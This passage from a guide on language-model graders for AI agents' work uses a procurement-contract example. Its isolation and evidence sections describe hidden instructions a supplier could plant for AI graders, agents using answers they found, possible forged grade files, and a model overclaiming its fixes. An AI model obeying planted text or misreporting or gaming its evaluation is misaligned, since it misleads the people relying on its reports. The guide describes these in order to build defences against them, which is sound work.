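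A model from another family is the better default grader for the contract company. Using the agents' own model is easiest to defend for criteria that the purchasing rules settle, such as liability. Even for those criteria, the company should run both models on the calibration set and count each one's false passes before choosing between them.

### Why nine graders can amount to two votes

If every model has its own bias, a panel from several families might seem to cancel them out. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five families did reduce self-preference on the writing instructions, though not to zero. How much a panel helps in general depends on how often its members make the same mistakes:

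effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of graders and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each grader's error has variance *v*, the average of *n* independent errors has variance *v* ÷ *n*, and correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*. The number of effective votes is the number of independent graders whose average would have the same variance. Nine graders count as nine if *r* is 0 and as one if *r* is 1.

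Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *r* for nine models from seven families. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel was worth

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes

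The number can never exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, however many similar graders join. Shared components similarly keep missed faults from falling below a minimum.

The next table compares the panel's majority vote with its best member on that task and three other tasks. The last column is Kohli's estimate for nine graders with the same individual error rates but independent errors.

| Task | Panel of nine | Best single grader | Nine independent graders |
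|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first collection | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better chatbot answer | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single grader matched the panel on the first task and beat it on the other three. Weaker members can outvote a strong one, and when their errors overlap, extra votes do little to correct them. On the first task, dropping Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points. Mixing developers helped only slightly. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas graders whose errors were independent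 would almost never all be wrong together.

The comparison is a little unfair to panels, because Kohli picked the best grader after seeing the correct answers, whereas a company has to find its best grader with a calibration set. The human annotators also disagreed on many of the sentence pairs, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But on pairs where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes. Ten human annotators were worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8, so people made more varied mistakes than models did.

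A panel can be more accurate than its best member. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel at Amazon that checks whether product descriptions support a stated attribute, such as a colour or material. Seven model families, each with three different prompts, made 21 graders. Their errors correlated at 0.36, so the 21 votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The majority vote was right for 95.2 per cent of products, against 92.1 per cent for the best single grader. Varying the model family helped more than varying the prompt. Three families with one prompt each averaged 91.8 per cent, while one family with three prompts averaged 89.9 per cent. All 21 verdicts cost about 2.3 cents per product.

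However, Amazon's method of deciding the correct answer favours the panel. Experts decided only the 11 per cent of cases where the panel's majority disagreed with the product's original label, and the label counted as correct in the rest. An audit suggests that the panel and the label were both wrong for about 2 per cent of all products. If the best single grader was right on half of those, the panel's real lead is about 1 point rather than 3.

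The two studies have similar numbers of effective votes but different winners because the formula doesn't account for each member's accuracy. Suppose the contract company takes the majority verdict of three graders, each of which misses 20 per cent of unacceptable recommendations. If their errors are independent, the false passes fall from 12 to about 6. If all three share a single verdict in 39 per cent of cases and reach independent ones in the rest, the false passes fall to between 8 and 9. But if the two added graders each miss 35 per cent, the false passes rise to about 13, even with independent errors. A panel is worth having only if its members are about equally good and the majority verdict beats the best of them on the calibration set.

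A second grader can still protect against an unlucky choice of the first. In the exam study, Lin found that panels of two were as reliable on average as panels of six, and that larger panels mainly improved the worst case.

### One human marker, one machine and a moderator

People and models make somewhat different mistakes, so pairing a person with a model could help more than adding more models. For Estonia's national exams, Karjus and colleagues suggest replacing one of the two human markers with a machine. A human moderator would settle large differences between the two marks.

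The researchers have not tried pairing a human marker with a model in a real exam, but they compared several models with human markers on 1,545 trial essays. On the essays from the final school year, GPT-4.1 gave 4.7 points more than the human average on a 27-point scale. Averaging one human mark with one GPT-4.1 mark would therefore raise results by more than 2 points, and the moderator might not be alerted. The examiners would first have to correct for GPT-4.1's usual leniency. On the younger pupils' essays, another OpenAI model, o4-mini, was neither lenient nor harsh overall.

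GPT-4.1 also wrote 20 essays and gave 19 of them full marks when it graded them. None of the 764 student essays from the final year received full marks from both human markers. Nobody else marked the model's essays, so some of its high marks may have been deserved, but an exam board would not want to rely on this grader where students might submit essays it wrote.

For contracts, the moderator would step in whenever the expert and the model reach different verdicts. The expert and model should grade separately, as Estonia's human markers do now. To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose that one expert working alone wrongly fails 5 per cent of acceptable recommendations and passes 10 per cent of unacceptable ones. Suppose also that the expert's errors are independent of the model's and that the moderator is always right. For the 200 recommendations, these assumptions give the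 following results.

| Arrangement | Expert readings | False passes | Acceptable ones failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |
| Expert alone | 200 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Model, then an expert rereads the fails | 62 | 16.8 | 0.7 |
| Model, then an expert rereads the passes | 138 | 1.2 | 20.3 |
| Expert and model, with a moderator | 235 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Two experts, with a moderator | 424 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

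The expert and the model together do nearly as well as two experts, with a little over half as many readings. The moderator is needed in about 35 cases.

Having an expert reread only the fails takes the least expert time, but it adds false passes, because the expert sometimes overturns a correct fail. An expert who sees the model's reason, such as a reference to clause 14, should make that mistake less often. Having the expert reread the passes catches most of the missed faults, but the expert then wrongly fails some acceptable recommendations. If the expert and the model tend to miss the same faults, every arrangement that combines them will perform worse than the table suggests.

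### A rule for stakes and volume

The choice of grader depends first on volume, because a model grader needs testing before anyone can rely on it. In the running example, experts had to assess 200 recommendations for the test. A company that considers 50 contracts a year would need four years of expert assessments before it could trust the model, so its experts might as well grade every recommendation themselves.

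With more contracts than that, the choice depends on how much harm a wrong grade does. Having experts reread the model's passes takes 138 readings and prevents about 11 false passes compared with using the model alone, or roughly 13 readings for each. The moderated pair leaves as many false passes as rereading does and needs 97 more readings, but it prevents about 20 wrongful fails, or roughly 5 extra readings for each. These figures lead to the following rule.

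- **Few contracts:** An expert grades each one, and a second expert also grades those where a mistake would be most expensive.
- **Many contracts, cheap mistakes:** If a false pass costs the company less than about 13 expert readings, one tested model from another family grades everything, and experts check a random sample.
- **Many contracts, expensive false passes:** If a false pass costs more than that, an expert also rereads every recommendation that the model passes.
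- **Many contracts, both mistakes expensive:** If a wrongful fail also costs more than about 5 readings, for example because the company loses a good supplier, an expert and the model grade everything and a moderator settles their disagreements.

A company should replace the 13 and the 5 with figures from its own calibration set. It can also apply the rule separately by contract value, so that a model alone grades low-value orders, such as printer paper, while an expert reads high-value contracts, such as the three-year packaging contract.

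## What the grader sees and how it reaches a verdict

Even a well-chosen grader can reach the wrong verdict if it has too little to read or reads something misleading. An expert who sees only the two-page advice to sign the packaging contract can't know that clause 14 exists. If the expert also reads the agents' notes, the expert may discover that the agents saw clause 14 and dismissed it, but may also find their reason convincing. Most additions to the grader's file can similarly either inform or mislead it.

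| The grader reads | Fault it can find | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation alone | No notice date, or advice that contradicts itself | A fluent text can seem complete |
| The contract and purchasing rules | A missed or misquoted clause | A supplier can hide instructions to the grader in the contract |
| The log of the agents' actions | A price check that the recommendation mentions but no agent ran | A plan can look like finished work |
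| A reference answer | A mistake the grader couldn't work out alone | The reference can be wrong, or the grader can credit its contents to the agents |
| The agents' own justification | Reasons that don't support the advice | The grader can adopt the agents' misreading |

### Answers, source files and action records

A grader can sometimes do well with little more than the final answer. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that produce reports, spreadsheets and slide decks from files such as blueprints and X-rays. The grading model opens the finished work but not the input files. In a study of 50 tasks, it agreed with human experts who had the input files on 96.2 per cent of verdicts. It passed 7.1 per cent of the criteria that most of the experts marked as failed.

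The grader could work without the inputs because the rubrics contain the answers. An expert spent three to eight hours preparing each task, including solving it, and each criterion gives the value or property to look for. The contract rubric has to work for every contract, so it can't list the clauses that break the rules. The grader has to find them in the documents, and it should also be able to look at the scanned pages. The *MKA* grader views pages as images and inspects the files with code, because extracted text leaves out charts and page images don't show spreadsheet formulas.

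A grader needs a record of the agent's actions when the rubric covers whether the work behind an answer took place. In the *FrontierPhysics* benchmark (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), agents carry out a research project and submit numerical results and a paper. An invented result can look normal in the paper, so the grading agent also gets the research agent's code, output files and action record, and can check whether that agent ran the calculation the paper describes.

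These records are long, and long records seem to be harder to grade. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how well 18 models reproduced the 2,458 yes-or-no verdicts by human annotators that make up their benchmark, RuVerBench. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met criteria that a grader credits and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. The best score was 94.7 per cent on research reports averaging about 7,100 tokens, or pieces of words, and 89.4 per cent on records of coding work averaging 49,400 tokens. Length is probably not the only reason for the difference, since coding records also contain failed attempts and repairs. The human annotators also had more trouble with the coding records.

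An action record can also make a grader believe something happened when it didn't. *OmniStepBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to find out what disease an author died of and save the answer in a file. The agent wrote the right answer inside a line of text that looked like a save command, but it never saved a file. The grading model gave it full marks. To avoid this mistake, the human annotators for RuVerBench had to check both the command and its result.

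The six contract criteria concern the content of the recommendation to the manager, so the grader doesn't normally need the agents' log. If the recommendation includes a claim that the agents compared the price with earlier orders, the company can give the grader the log entry for that lookup, without the agents' surrounding notes.

### Reference answers and the system's own reasons

A reference answer helps most when the grader couldn't solve the task itself, as Lin's exam study showed. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the grading agent compares submitted work with human-verified reference material and doesn't try to produce its own solution.

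However, the grader can confuse the reference with the work it is grading. In another case from Liu and colleagues, an agent had to find suspicious values in a table of places and populations, and it answered that there were none. The rubric listed two, and the grading model praised the agent for finding both.

A reference can also make a grader reject a good answer that uses different reasoning. Wahi reports that an agent and a human reviewer both flagged a revenue target that didn't belong in a services agreement. The agent explained that the contractor couldn't deliver such a target, while the human had written that it belonged in another type of contract. The grading model failed the agent because a standard phrase was missing.

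New contracts have no reference answer, but the 200 recommendations in the calibration set have expert assessments. The grader must not see these assessments during the test. If it did, the company would be measuring how well the grader copies them, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity would look better than they are.

The system's own reasons are harder to leave out, because they are often part of the solution. The contract grader has to read them to check whether the recommendation describes the contract accurately. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark for coding agents, in which the agents had to make the fraud labels in some training data trustworthy. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired more than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it failed because its report began by claiming that it had fixed the labelling when known problems remained. Sonnet accurately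 reported what it had fixed and what it couldn't fix. A grader that saw only the repairs would probably have preferred Opus.

None of these benchmarks ran the same grader with and without the system's justification, so they don't show how strongly the justification sways a verdict. As a simple precaution, the contract grader can read the contract and list every term that breaks the purchasing rules before it opens the recommendation. It can then compare that list with the agents' account. The file omits the notes and earlier drafts.

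### Isolation in current benchmarks

Agents that can find the answers will sometimes use them, as they did in six of Wahi's test suites. *Continual Learning Exam* prevents this by hiding the reference material and the rubric from the agent. Each grading request starts a new container, a sealed-off software environment, and the agent and the grader can run on separate machines. The system logs every request so that someone can repeat the grading. The *MKA* and *FrontierPhysics* graders also run in their own environments, and the *MKA* grader has no web access.

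The *sudo L7* grader works in the agent's container, where it can run the agent's code, but this arrangement needs more safeguards. The rubric arrives only after the agent has finished. The software then stops any programs the agent left running, and the grader ignores instruction files in the workspace. The software takes the grade from the grader's own output, not from a file, because the agent could have planted a forged file. Heiner and colleagues also record signs of tampering, such as altered system software.

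The contract grader doesn't have to run anything the agents built, so a separate environment is the simpler choice, but it won't protect the grader from the documents themselves. A supplier could add an instruction in white text for AI readers to approve the contract. The grader should be instructed to treat everything in the contract and the recommendation as material to judge, never as an order to follow, though this lowers the risk without removing it. Isolation also doesn't show who could have altered the documents before they arrived, which the evidence grade in Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol covers.

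The grader doesn't need to be told how much each criterion counts. In *sudo L7*, it judges every criterion without seeing the severities, which software applies afterwards. Heiner and colleagues can therefore rescore old verdicts under a new rule without grading anything again. Hiding the severities probably also helps because a grader that sees them might be less likely to give a verdict that fails the whole solution, but they did not test this.

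Models can also be poor judges of severity. One contract in Wahi's tests broke the rules with a 36-month, automatically renewing term and also had a stray semicolon. The agent flagged the term, but the grading model failed the agent for not flagging the semicolon. The contract company should therefore remove the weights and the word "critical" from the grader's copy of the rubric and have a program add them later.

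### One criterion, step by step

For the packaging contract, the grader could work through the liability criterion as follows.

1. Before opening the recommendation, the grader searches the contract and all its annexes for liability terms and compares each one with the rules. It finds that clause 14 breaks them.
2. It copies the words of clause 14 and of the rule, with their locations. It then searches the whole recommendation for a statement that clause 14 breaks the rule, and copies the sentence if there is one.
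3. It writes a short reason and then decides. To count the criterion as met, it needs a quotation from the recommendation for every offending term.
4. If missing or unreadable material could change the verdict, it answers "cannot tell" and names the material.
5. It records the verdict with the evidence and moves on to the next criterion.

The record would look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
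| Contract | Clause 14 limits the supplier's liability to one month's fees |
| Purchasing rule | Suppliers must accept liability for at least twelve months' fees |
| Recommendation | No statement about clause 14 on either page |
| Reason | The recommendation omits a term that breaks the rules |
| Verdict | Unmet |

A missing annex wouldn't change this verdict, because one omitted term is enough to fail the criterion. If the recommendation had named clause 14, however, the annex might still contain another offending term, so the right answer would be "cannot tell".

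Steps 2 and 3 resemble the rules that Peng and colleagues gave their human annotators, who could count a criterion as met only if they found positive evidence for it, not just because they noticed no problem. The rules also told annotators to accept different wording and to add no requirements of their own. Models credit partly met criteria, and they also add requirements. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described the right software filters because the answer didn't call them a necessary safeguard.

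The annotators could also report an unclear item instead of guessing, but the models had to answer yes or no, so RuVerBench doesn't show how well they would use "cannot tell". A model could overuse that answer on hard items, so the company should count how often it appears in the calibration set. RuVerBench also makes grading look somewhat easier than it is, because Peng and colleagues removed about 6 per cent of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify.

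### Batches, wording and repeated votes

Grading six criteria in one call to a model is cheaper than making six calls, because the model reads the contract only once. Peng and colleagues tested single-call grading, two changes of wording and repeated votes on a fifth of RuVerBench with six models. The strict wording required the grader to credit only explicit and complete fulfilment, while the flexible wording required it to accept any equivalent expression. The table shows how many points each choice added to or took from the balanced accuracy of four of the models on coding records.

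| Model | Two criteria per call | Five criteria per call | Strict wording | Flexible wording | Majority of five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −20.0 | −19.7 | −9.2 | −2.5 | +3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −8.9 | −31.6 | −1.0 | −8.1 | +4.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.9 | −35.4 | −4.6 | −4.1 | +1.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −1.9 | −25.8 | +2.8 | +1.8 | +0.3 |

Batching several criteria into one call lowered performance the most. With four or five criteria per call, all six models did worse on coding records. On the much shorter research reports, the effects were smaller and mixed, and four criteria per call lowered performance by at most 1.9 points.

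The exact figures for coding are uncertain. Only 17 per cent of the coding criteria in RuVerBench are unmet, so the part used here probably contains about 29 unmet criteria. Balanced accuracy gives these criteria half the weight, so a few changed verdicts on them can move a score by several points. But losses of 20 points or more are too large and too consistent to be chance.

The *MKA* grader seems to contradict this result, because it judges about 71 criteria per task in one session and still agrees closely with experts. It is an agent that can reopen the files for each criterion, whereas the models in RuVerBench got the whole record in one prompt and had to answer at once. That difference may explain the discrepancy, but nobody has tested this directly. Since a contract with annexes can be as long as a coding record, the contract company should start with one criterion per call and combine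 criteria only if the calibration set shows no loss. Even with one criterion per call, grading costs far less than an expert's reading.

No wording was best for every model. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, and the strict version did raise the scores of the two weakest of the six models by 8.5 and 11.8 points on coding records. But it lowered the score of Kimi K2.6, the strongest, by 9.2 points. A model's strictness also varied with the type of work. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict with coding agents and too lenient with research reports. The company therefore has to retest the wording whenever it changes the grading model.

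Repeated votes by the same model helped a little, and most of the gain came from the first three to five. If a grader judges a criterion correctly with probability *p* on each independent try, then

chance that a majority of three is right = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 0.8, the majority is right 90 per cent of the time. With *p* at 0.3, it is right only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a single vote. Voting therefore corrects occasional mistakes but makes habitual ones more likely. For GPT-OSS-120B on coding records, the harm outweighed the benefit, and nine votes scored 3.6 points lower than one.

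The contract grader's 12 false passes could be a mixture of both. Suppose that it always passes 8 of the 60 unacceptable recommendations, has a 20 per cent chance of passing each of another 20, and always fails the rest. A single vote then gives 12 false passes on average, a majority of three about 10, and a majority of nine about 8.4. Adding votes would never catch the 8 that it always passes, so the money for further votes would be better spent on a different grader.

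### Writing the reason before the score

The obvious way to correct a grader's habitual mistakes is to rewrite its instructions. Wahi tried this with a model that rated 54 folders of software from 1 to 5. Its ratings were too high. For example, it gave a robustness score of 4 to a service that used up memory until it crashed, while a human expert had given that service a 1. Over six rounds, the instructions changed as follows.

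| Round | Change | Exact matches with the reference scores | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions against leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum score for code that leaks memory | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to reason through a series of checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum score for a related fault in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
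| 6 | Reason before score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 brought no overall progress. Round 6 put the reason before the score in the output and kept the rubric's wording the same. A model that gives the score first can use the reason to defend a score it has already chosen, instead of letting the reason affect the score.

The gain is small in absolute terms. Exact matches rose from 23 of the 54 folders in round 5 to 28, which is only three more than in round 1. Each figure comes from a single run. People scored 15 of the folders, and a model tuned to imitate them supplied the other 39 reference scores, so part of the improvement may be closer agreement with that model.

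The order of verdict and reason may also matter less for models that reason before they write. For research reports, RuVerBench asked for "yes" or "no" first and a justification afterwards, and the best model still scored 94.7 per cent with its reasoning turned on. But putting the reason first has no downside, so it is a sensible default for the contract grader. Wahi's other rounds are a reason not to spend weeks rewording a rubric without measuring each change.

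### Grading the finished work in one reading

How a grading model reads the work can matter more than which model is used. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes an exam that students take as a typed conversation with an AI interviewer. A second, hidden model updates its assessment after every message, determines what the interviewer asks next and gives the final grade. Both ran on GPT-5.2. Students could earn the top grade only for knowledge they offered without detailed prompting.

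After the course, Claude Fable 5 regraded 40 of these conversations using the same rubric, reading each transcript in full. Its grades matched the original ones exactly in only 35 per cent of cases, although 80 per cent were within one level on the four-level scale. It gave 2 top grades, compared with the original grader's 20.

To check whether the change of model explained this, Challen and Zilles also had GPT-5.2 regrade the complete transcripts. Its new grades matched Claude Fable 5's exactly in 65 per cent of cases, and its own original grades in only about a third. The grading method was therefore the main cause. The original grader had built up its assessment message by message, and it seems to have credited students with points that the interviewer's questions had drawn out.

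Disagreement alone doesn't show which grades were right. The two authors agreed on only six of the ten transcripts they graded themselves. A later test with a simulated student is better evidence. The student knew everything but never volunteered more than one fact per question, so the rules allowed at most the second-highest grade. The original method gave the highest grade, while a single reading of the whole transcript gave the third-highest.

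A contract grader that followed the agents' drafts as they developed could make the same mistake. It might credit the final version with a liability warning that was in the second draft but has since been removed. The grader should start only when the recommendation is finished and read it in a fresh session. If the company uses a checking agent to guide the work, that agent's running assessment should not become the grade.

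### Credit without evidence

Even with these precautions, a grader will sometimes give credit for work that wasn't done. Liu and colleagues added a second check for such cases. Their first grading model scored 4,096 runs by AI agents. Fixed rules then flagged positive scores with little evidence of work, for example where the agent had written no file or used no tool. For each flagged score, a model from another family read the task, the record of the agent's actions, the finished work, the rubric and the first grader's reasons. It could keep the score or set it to zero.

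The rules flagged 182 scores, and the second model rejected 143 of them. In 86 of these cases, the agent repeated the same steps until it ran out of room and left the task unfinished. In another 26, the grader mistook the reference answer for the agent's. In 20, it assumed that commands had been run when the agent had only written them out as text. Small models running on the team's own hardware accounted for 124 of the 143, so a company using a stronger system should expect a different mix.

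The check can lower a score but never raise one, so it can't correct the grade when the first grader wrongly fails good work. It also misses undeserved credit that doesn't trigger a rule, such as credit for a polished report based on a misread clause.

For contracts, the rules can be simpler because the grader has to quote its evidence. A program can flag every "met" verdict on the liability, price and exit criteria that has no quotation, or whose quotation doesn't appear word for word in the recommendation. This would catch a grader that quoted the contract or the rubric by mistake. A second model or an expert would then decide the flagged verdicts. The check can change the grade but not the recommendation, so the review remains non-operational. The company should run the calibration set through the same check, because error rates measured without it wouldn't apply to this grading procedure.

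## Measuring the grader's reliability

Once the grading procedure is set, the contract company needs to know how far to trust the grader's verdicts. This takes three tests, because a grader can do well on one and badly on another. As an example, the table shows how a grader that passes every recommendation without reading it would perform on the company's 200 recommendations, of which the experts found 140 acceptable.

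| Question | Test | Result for a grader that passes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Does the grader repeat itself? | Grade the same solutions several times in fresh sessions | Same verdict every time |
| Does it agree with experts? | Compare its verdicts with those of experts who assessed the same solutions | 70% agreement, but none of the 60 unacceptable solutions caught |
| Does its verdict depend on the solution? | Change a solution so that the right verdict changes | Verdict never changes |

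### Grading the same work again

A grader's ratings on single criteria can look steadier than its overall grades. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked AI agents to write follow-ups to scientific papers, and had two grading agents assess 52 of the results four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave 86.5 per cent of these follow-ups the same overall grade all four times, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7 per cent. Yet Claude Opus 5.5 was steadier on individual rubric items, repeating its rating on 93 to 95 per cent of them, compared with 88 to 90 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

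This is because a paper had to satisfy every item in a check to pass it, so one changed rating can change the grade unless the paper also fails other items. Claude Opus 5.5 seems to have changed its ratings more often on the items that decided the result. GPT-6 Astra was also perfectly consistent about which papers passed both the integrity and completeness checks, but only because it never passed a paper on both.

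The contract company should measure how often the overall verdict changes, as well as the verdict on each criterion. Suppose the grader repeats its verdict on each criterion for 95 per cent of recommendations, and changes on different criteria are independent. The verdicts on both critical criteria will then stay the same for about 90 per cent of recommendations, and the verdicts on all six criteria for only about 74 per cent.

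Repeated grading also shows how often verdicts change when the criteria stay the same. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted medical rubrics from HealthBench to Japanese health care and compared them with a plain translation. Verdicts differed on 17.7 per cent of the modified criteria, but grading again without any modification changed 7.3 per cent. If the contract company rewords a criterion and 7 per cent of the verdicts change, the new wording may have had no effect.

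A grader can easily be repeatable without being accurate. A model's temperature setting controls how random its word choices are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested 11 models on scoring essays and attributes between 38 and 100 per cent of the variation between repeats to this setting. Lowering the temperature hardly changed how harsh or lenient the models were, so a biased grader at a low temperature will give nearly the same wrong score every time.

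*Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives an example with models that pick the better of two answers. On one benchmark, the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeatability, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.977. But Qwen changed its verdict on 18.9 per cent of the pairs when the two answers swapped places, compared with 3.5 per cent for Gemini. Qwen's verdicts were repeatable partly because they depended on the order of the answers.

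Four runs on about 50 recommendations are enough to estimate roughly how often the contract grader changes its verdict, but not to establish its usual verdict on one borderline case. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that, across 29 tasks, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95 per cent chance of matching the majority of 50 runs.

### Agreement on the 200 recommendations

The experts' and the grader's verdicts on the calibration set fit into a small table.

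| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts find acceptable | 126 | 14 | 140 |
| Experts find unacceptable | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 138 | 62 | 200 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. The grader and the experts agree on 126 + 48 = 174 recommendations, so raw agreement is 87 per cent.

Some of that agreement would occur even if the grader handed out its 138 passes at random. It passes 69 per cent of recommendations and the experts accept 70 per cent, so they would both approve 0.69 × 0.70 = 48.3 per cent by chance. They would both reject 0.31 × 0.30 = 9.3 per cent. Chance agreement is therefore 57.6 per cent. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the grader covers:

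kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.87 − 0.576) ÷ (1 − 0.576) = 0.69

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Now suppose the agents improve, so that 190 of 200 recommendations are acceptable, while the grader's error rates stay the same. The grader passes 171 of the 190 acceptable recommendations and 2 of the 10 unacceptable ones. Raw agreement rises to 89.5 per cent, but kappa falls to 0.39. The last column shows the results for a grader that passes all 200 of these recommendations.

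| Measure | 140 of 200 acceptable | 190 of 200 acceptable | 190 acceptable, grader passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Raw agreement | 87% | 89.5% | 95% |
| Chance agreement | 57.6% | 82.9% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Share of fails that are right | 77% | 30% | no fails |

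Raw agreement rises because the grader recognises acceptable work more reliably than unacceptable work, and the second set contains more acceptable work. Kappa falls because two graders who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. In the first set, perfect agreement is 42.4 points above chance agreement, and the grader falls 13 points short of perfect. In the second, perfect agreement is only 17.1 points above chance, and the grader falls 10.5 points short.

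In the second set, 19 of the 27 recommendations that the grader fails are acceptable, so the manager would notice that most of its warnings are false alarms. The lower kappa reflects this, but it doesn't mean that the grader has got worse at its task.

Some researchers add a statistic that is less sensitive to this imbalance. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), a test of agents that summarise medical evidence, reports Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa because most of the criteria are met most of the time. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and usually stays high when one verdict dominates. But AC1, like kappa, is not safe to report alone, because the grader that passes everything scores 0.95 on it, higher than the grader that reads the contracts.

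The company should report sensitivity and specificity first, with the counts behind them, because a change in the share of acceptable work doesn't by itself change either figure. They can still change if the remaining faults become harder to spot. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two, is 0.85 in both sets, but it doesn't show which kind of error the grader makes. Kappa is useful for comparing the grader with a second expert on the same recommendations, and anyone who quotes it should also give the share of acceptable work.

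The report should also give the ranges of uncertainty. With 140 acceptable recommendations, the true sensitivity probably lies between 84 and 94 per cent. The specificity estimate is based on only 60 unacceptable recommendations, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 68 to 88 per cent. The company should make the same table for each criterion, since a grader can be reliable about notice dates but poor at finding liability terms.

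### Numeric scores

If the company uses the weighted score as well as the verdict, it also needs a measure of agreement between numerical scores. Correlation is a common choice, but it only shows whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose the experts give five recommendations 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent, and the grader scores each of them 20 points lower. The correlation is a perfect 1, but with a pass mark of 70 per cent, the experts pass three recommendations and the grader passes one.

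The intraclass correlation, or ICC, can take account of such differences in level:

ICC = variance between solutions ÷ (variance between solutions + variance between graders + remaining variance)

In the example, the variance between recommendations is 250, the variance between the two sets of scores is 200, and the residual variance is zero. The ICC is therefore 250 ÷ 450, or 0.56. Like kappa, the ICC depends on the sample. If all the recommendations were about equally good, it would fall even if the grader's errors stayed the same size.

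The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has several versions, and a report should name the one it uses. ICC(2,1) measures the reliability of a single grader and counts constant leniency as an error, while ICC(2,k) measures the reliability of the average of *k* graders and is normally higher. ICC(3) usually ignores constant leniency. *RubricsTree* (2026) uses ICC(3) to compare graders of health advice with six medical experts, and reports 0.291 with a general rubric and 0.876 with a more detailed one. The improvement is large, but a grader could reach 0.876 and still be too generous to every answer.

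A change in prompt can bring a grader's marks closer to the human marks on average but make its ranking of students less accurate. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Gemini 3.1 Pro marked about 28 exams with a strict prompt and then with a lenient one. The lenient prompt reduced its average error on the total score from 12.66 to 8.00 points, but its correlation with the human marks fell from 0.58 to 0.34. The lenient prompt is better, at least on average, for deciding who reaches a fixed mark, but the strict one is better for ranking students.

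### Building the calibration set

The calibration set should consist of real recommendations written by the current agents, because results from human work may not apply to theirs. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), law graders and several models scored solutions to German legal cases. Scores from the main grading model, GPT-5.4-mini, correlated with the human scores at 0.76 for solutions written by people but only 0.64 for those written by AI. The comparison covers only 45 solutions, 15 of them from AI systems, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

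The set also needs enough unacceptable recommendations. If only 5 per cent of the agents' recommendations are unacceptable, a random sample of 200 will contain about 10 of them. A grader that correctly rejects 8 of those 10 could have a true specificity anywhere from 49 to 94 per cent. To find 60 unacceptable recommendations, the experts would have to read about 1,200.

Having the experts read mainly what the grader has failed saves time, but it makes the grader seem to catch more of the unacceptable recommendations than it does, unless the calculation accounts for the unread passes. Suppose that, of 1,200 recommendations, the grader fails 48 of the 60 unacceptable ones and 114 of the acceptable ones. The experts read all 162 fails and a random 100 of the 1,038 passes, and find one unacceptable recommendation among the passes. The grader then appears to have caught 48 of 49, or 98 per cent.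 But the experts read only about one pass in ten, so the one false pass represents about ten. The better estimate is 48 of 58, or 82 per cent. If the experts had found three false passes in the sample, the estimate would be 61 per cent.

A safer approach is to add contracts based on features unrelated to the grader, such as their length or an unfamiliar supplier. These contracts will probably contain more of the agents' mistakes. They may also be harder to grade, so the company should report the error rates for them separately.

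Two experts should assess each recommendation without seeing the grader's verdict or each other's. They should first decide whether they would accept the recommendation by their own professional standards, and only then work through the rubric. Their initial decision tests the whole grading method, including the rubric, while their rubric answers test how well the grader applies each criterion.

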